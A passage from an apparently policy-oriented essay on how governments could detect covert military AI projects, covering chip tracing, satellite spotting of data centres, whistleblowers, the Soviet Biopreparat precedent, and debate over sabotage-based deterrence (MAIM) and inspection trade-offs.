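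Larger changes can also come quickly. Turchin and Denkenberger write that in the 1940s armed forces adopted promising nuclear, rocket and computer research and sped it up with generous funding.

Such changes could soon outnumber the screen's original errors. In the first example, the screen correctly clears about 940 harmless projects and misses one dangerous project. If one in 200 of the cleared projects becomes dangerous each year, nearly five will have become dangerous after a year. A screener who spent that year making the original test more accurate would have worked on the smaller problem.

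Repeating the whole screen every month would catch changes sooner but would also produce many more false alarms. If the errors were independent from month to month, a harmless project would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false flag in a year. It makes more sense to recheck a project when it gets a new owner, a contract that mentions weapons, or access to a large data centre. To do this, the screener needs to record why each project passed. A project needs another look if it passed because it had no military customer and then gets one, or if it passed because it had only 16 chips and then gets 20,000.

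## Can a secret military AI project be found?

A screener can recheck only the projects already on a list, and a government can keep a secret project off it. Budgets, contracts, acknowledgements and research papers are records that somebody chose to publish. If a state withholds them or publishes false ones, an outsider who relies on open sources will probably find a harmless-looking project or nothing.

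### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian biotechnology institutes, to develop and produce such weapons. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that Biopreparat had 52 sites, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of them. At its height the network probably employed at least 50,000 people.

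The three criteria would have worked badly here. The money went through a nominally civilian organisation, and the sum was small for a strategic weapon, at least 1.5 billion roubles in the first 15 years. The Ministry of Defence ultimately controlled the work, but the institutes appeared to be civilian medical and scientific institutes. Their scientists' obvious ability would not have distinguished them from any large drug company.

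The Soviet government also gave every secret activity a cover story, which insiders called a "legend". *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) explains that work on a dangerous virus would be presented as vaccine research. A real programme of defence against germ warfare provided further cover. If a local official became curious about an institute, the staff could say its work was defensive and therefore secret. Most of the scientists and engineers did not know the ultimate purpose of their work.

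At least one public warning came in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological weapons facility. The outbreak made Western governments suspicious, according to the National Security Archive, but Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat. Davis writes that a senior British official was still describing the threat from biological weapons as "nebulous".

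The programme came to light after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a second senior defector followed in 1992. But when Davis wrote in 1999, Western experts had still not been able to visit the Ministry of Defence's own facilities.

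The case makes detection look slightly harder than it was, because for years few people were trying. Davis says that after 1972 Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets for work on biological weapons. Governments now watch foreign AI closely, and a large AI project needs more conspicuous equipment than a germ laboratory does.

### Tracing the chips

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places AI computing between two older arms control problems, missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of thousands of AI chips is a big industrial installation, like a silo, but like a fermenter it has many legitimate uses.

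Outsiders can start with the chips, because few companies can make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Analysts can therefore estimate how many chips exist and then look for their owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, which estimated the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them.

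Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million chips to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since Colossus, one of the world's largest AI training sites, has about 200,000 chips.

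Smuggling is one reason for gaps in the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. One estimate was based on indictments and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and another on the number of dealers in China and the volumes they sold. The two roughly agreed, but both depend on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling.

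A missing chip is weak evidence of a military project. Export controls give ordinary Chinese companies a reason to buy from smugglers, and one broker in Epoch AI's collection was arranging a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. Finding a chip's owner may not reveal who is using it, because most leading AI developers use chips that belong to somebody else. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks only ownership.

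### Cooling, power and buildings

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and their cooling equipment is often visible from above. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten compare what an analyst might see at sites of three sizes. The last column gives the time each site would need to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold, based on Scher and colleagues' optimistic arithmetic.

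| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Where else such equipment is found | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Mostly on much larger buildings | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 4 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on what may be a 12-metre container | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings | 3 years |

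The largest of these sites stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, but only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site a tenth of the size looks like any other building with a chiller on the roof.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW that nobody has tried to hide. They acknowledge that this figure comes from a single study, in which a program classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four buildings are too few to establish where the limit lies, and intelligence agencies may do better with secret methods. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the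 top of that range would be difficult.

Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because it draws nearly the same power day and night, while demand from most offices and shops rises and falls. But cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States has at least 137 of them, averaging 75 MW each. Refrigerated warehouses and some factories have fairly flat demand too. An investigator would need the electricity company's help to see the records, and a government with a secret project is unlikely to permit that.

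### Why detection fails first

Several proposed treaties would limit AI by controlling chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job of enforcing such a treaty into three tasks: checking how people use chips at known sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding chips that are elsewhere. The first two tasks stay manageable even if a small number of chips becomes dangerous, because inspectors know where the chips are or can follow them from the factory. In the worst case, governments could cut the power to a known site or stop chip production, but neither measure helps with a site that nobody has found.

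The lower the limit on training runs, the smaller the sites inspectors must be able to find. The strictest of the proposed treaties would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and the most permissive would allow up to 10^27. By the table's arithmetic, a site with 1,000 H100s would reach the lower limit in 12 days but would take more than 30 years to reach the higher one, so inspectors enforcing the higher limit could largely ignore it. As better methods reduce the computing needed for a dangerous system, a treaty would need a lower limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites among many more candidates.

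Some military software can be developed without a dedicated building that an investigator could find. The drone-targeting company imagined earlier needed four rented chips for two days, which would not noticeably change any data centre's electricity use or cooling.

### What a map of data centres can show

Epoch AI had located only about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power by November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten use this figure, but the share had reached 46 per cent by 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Much of the computing power that seemed hidden in 2025 was probably in places nobody had searched yet.

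Epoch AI learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, then studies satellite images and any building permits it can find. Its researchers look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They estimate the site's power use from the number and size of its cooling fans, and then estimate the number of chips from the power use. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the estimates from cooling equipment were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure.

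This method depends heavily on openness. American local governments often put permits online, and most sites on the map are in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that images work well for following construction but poorly for finding data centres from scratch. Some data centres are hard to recognise even when nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

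Images are more useful for checking a company's claims about a known site. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates announced that the site's steel structures were complete. Satellite images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. In Memphis, photographs taken from a chartered aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at the Colossus site, where the owner had permission for 15.

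Even a perfect map would not show who uses the chips, which is the most important fact for a screener. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangements for a particular building are often secret. Arrangements at sites abroad are often secret too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American site. That estimate helps to compare the two countries' resources, but an analyst could not tell by looking at the roof whether an army was renting part of the building.

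### People who know

Information about who uses a building usually has to come from people. Scher asks how governments could enforce a ban on some kinds of AI research, and considers three kinds of violator: a state running a covert project, perhaps with secret data centres; an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is skilled at AI and usually obeys the law; and a rogue academic or small group, possibly acting from conviction. Inspectors can monitor a company they know about, but they have to discover a covert state project before they can monitor it.

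Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, eight of them for covert projects, and ranks whistleblowers first among the eight. He suggests secure and anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the rewards on a US programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The ranking is an informal judgement, but the Soviet case supports it.

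The number of people who understand a project matters more than the number who work on it. If each of them has the same small chance, r, of reporting it in a given year, then for n people over t years:

Chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − r)^(n × t)

Suppose r, the chance that an informed person exposes the project in a given year, is one in 1,000. Over three years, a project with 50 informed people would have a 14 per cent chance of exposure, and one with 1,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. This rate is invented, and the real one may be much lower under a government that punishes informants severely. If 1,000 people had understood Biopreparat's purpose, the same rate would have produced about one informant a year, but the first defector appeared after about 15 years.

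Intelligence agencies can also watch people and organisations that already seem likely to do the research. Scher mentions intercepted communications, conversations with researchers and those close to them, and financial records that might reveal hiring or chip rentals. To find projects that nobody suspects, agencies first have to work out who could run one. Since relatively few people can do frontier research, a group of them leaving their jobs at the same time would be worth investigating.

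A sudden drop in publications on a topic can also point to a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. This sign is weaker for AI because companies already keep many of their methods private for commercial reasons.

Some of Scher's other methods need a treaty, or at least the host government's consent. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical plants. An international judge could issue search warrants for laboratories and computers, which may hold useful evidence because researchers keep notes on their experiments. The convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used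 this power.

The remaining methods are less certain. Undercover officers could pose as members of a secret project and see which researchers agree to join it, or which chip owners agree to sell or rent to it. Investigators could also use lie detectors. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them for their own staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal might justify a closer look. Such a signal is a reasonable basis for another interview, but a much less reasonable one for a military strike.

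Automation could make all these methods less useful. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people will know enough to report it, or to reveal it if they defect or seek asylum.

### Sabotage as a response

A government that finds a dangerous foreign project might complain, impose sanctions or attack the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence scheme mentioned earlier, on the threat of attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, the contractor that built Defense Llama.

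Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might quickly invent weapons that could overwhelm every rival, and perhaps defences against nuclear missiles. Rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would try to disable the project, first with cyberattacks and later possibly with missiles. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from an open bid for dominance.

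MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but it requires a government to act on its judgement of an unfinished project. Under nuclear deterrence, the threat is to retaliate after an attack, so a government can wait until it knows that one has happened.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments cannot make this judgement well enough. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm could matter as much and leave no visible trace. American policymakers said they were surprised in January 2025 when DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress could also be too quick for spies to report in time, and it might come from any of a dozen or more laboratories.

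Arnold considers both kinds of error dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and start a war by sabotaging it. Or it might miss a new design and do nothing until China had an unbeatable lead. Fear of the second error makes the first more likely, as a simple calculation shows. Let p be the probability that a suspicious project really is a bid for dominance, W the harm from wrongly attacking a harmless project, and M the harm from leaving a dangerous one alone. If an attack always works and has no cost when it is justified, a government that wants to minimise expected harm will attack when:

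p > W ÷ (W + M)

A government that thinks M is nine times as bad as W will attack at any probability above 10 per cent. At probabilities just above that threshold, about nine out of 10 of the projects it attacked would be harmless. Arnold adds that each side may expect the other to reason this way and decide to strike first.

### The reply

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to Arnold with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Both essays appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that states will spy on each other and prepare sabotage whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, and that the proposal makes this less dangerous by adding agreed warnings, milder steps before severe ones, and eventually inspections.

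They also suggest that governments watch for "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A critic had argued that recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

Their reply explains why a government might sabotage a rival's AI project better than it explains how the government would know when to do so. They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage anyway, so rejecting MAIM would not remove the danger. But a theory of deterrence should also make mistakes less likely, and warnings only help if a government can tell when a rival has crossed the line. That could be hard, because the computers running an intelligence recursion may look the same from outside before and after it begins.

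Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think most laboratories' security is lax enough for a capable state to steal their information. A government that could read a laboratory's internal messages could learn its purpose directly, without having to infer it from the facilities.

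Rivals would probably notice a data centre large enough for a superintelligence project. Its size would be much less help in telling the project from civilian AI, because the largest civilian data centres are just as conspicuous. The company that runs a popular chatbot may also be the one closest to superintelligence, and may use the same chips for both. Espionage could distinguish the two kinds of work, but only while security stays poor, and a laboratory that fears sabotage has a strong reason to improve its security.

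### Access that reassures a rival also exposes secrets

A state with nothing to hide could let its rival inspect it. Daley uses the nuclear test ban talks of 1963 to show why this is difficult. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side needed some inspections on the other's territory. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could reassure the side carrying them out but also let it spy, and no scientific calculation could settle the right number. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

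Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large AI training runs in advance. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even a series of brief reports might show how often the laboratory runs experiments. A rival could store the data and learn more from it years later with better AI.

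A state that fears spying may restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand further access. Those demands can then deepen the first state's fear. Better monitoring tools do not necessarily help, because they also extract more secrets from the same information. Arnold similarly argues that a spy who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal what it has learned.

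Daley would design monitoring so that inspectors receive only the answer to the agreed question and the inspected state can check what information left the site. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a determined government. Daley also thinks political opponents could always describe some remaining way to cheat and call the whole agreement unverifiable.

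The two sides also need a reason to agree. Daley expects a country that is behind to welcome warning of its rival's progress, while a country that thinks its lead will be permanent has little to gain from giving that warning. Hendrycks and Khoja believe the threat of sabotage would change the leader's mind, because openness would then protect its data centres. A leader that believed the threat might agree, but it could also guard its data centres more heavily.

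Inspections would have to be fast. Daley writes that if monitors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, the result is "information, not a warning". On 10,000 H100s, a run as large as Grok-3's would take about a year and a half, which leaves time to settle a dispute over access. A run at the European threshold would take about 12 days, so inspectors who needed two weeks to arrange a visit would arrive too late.
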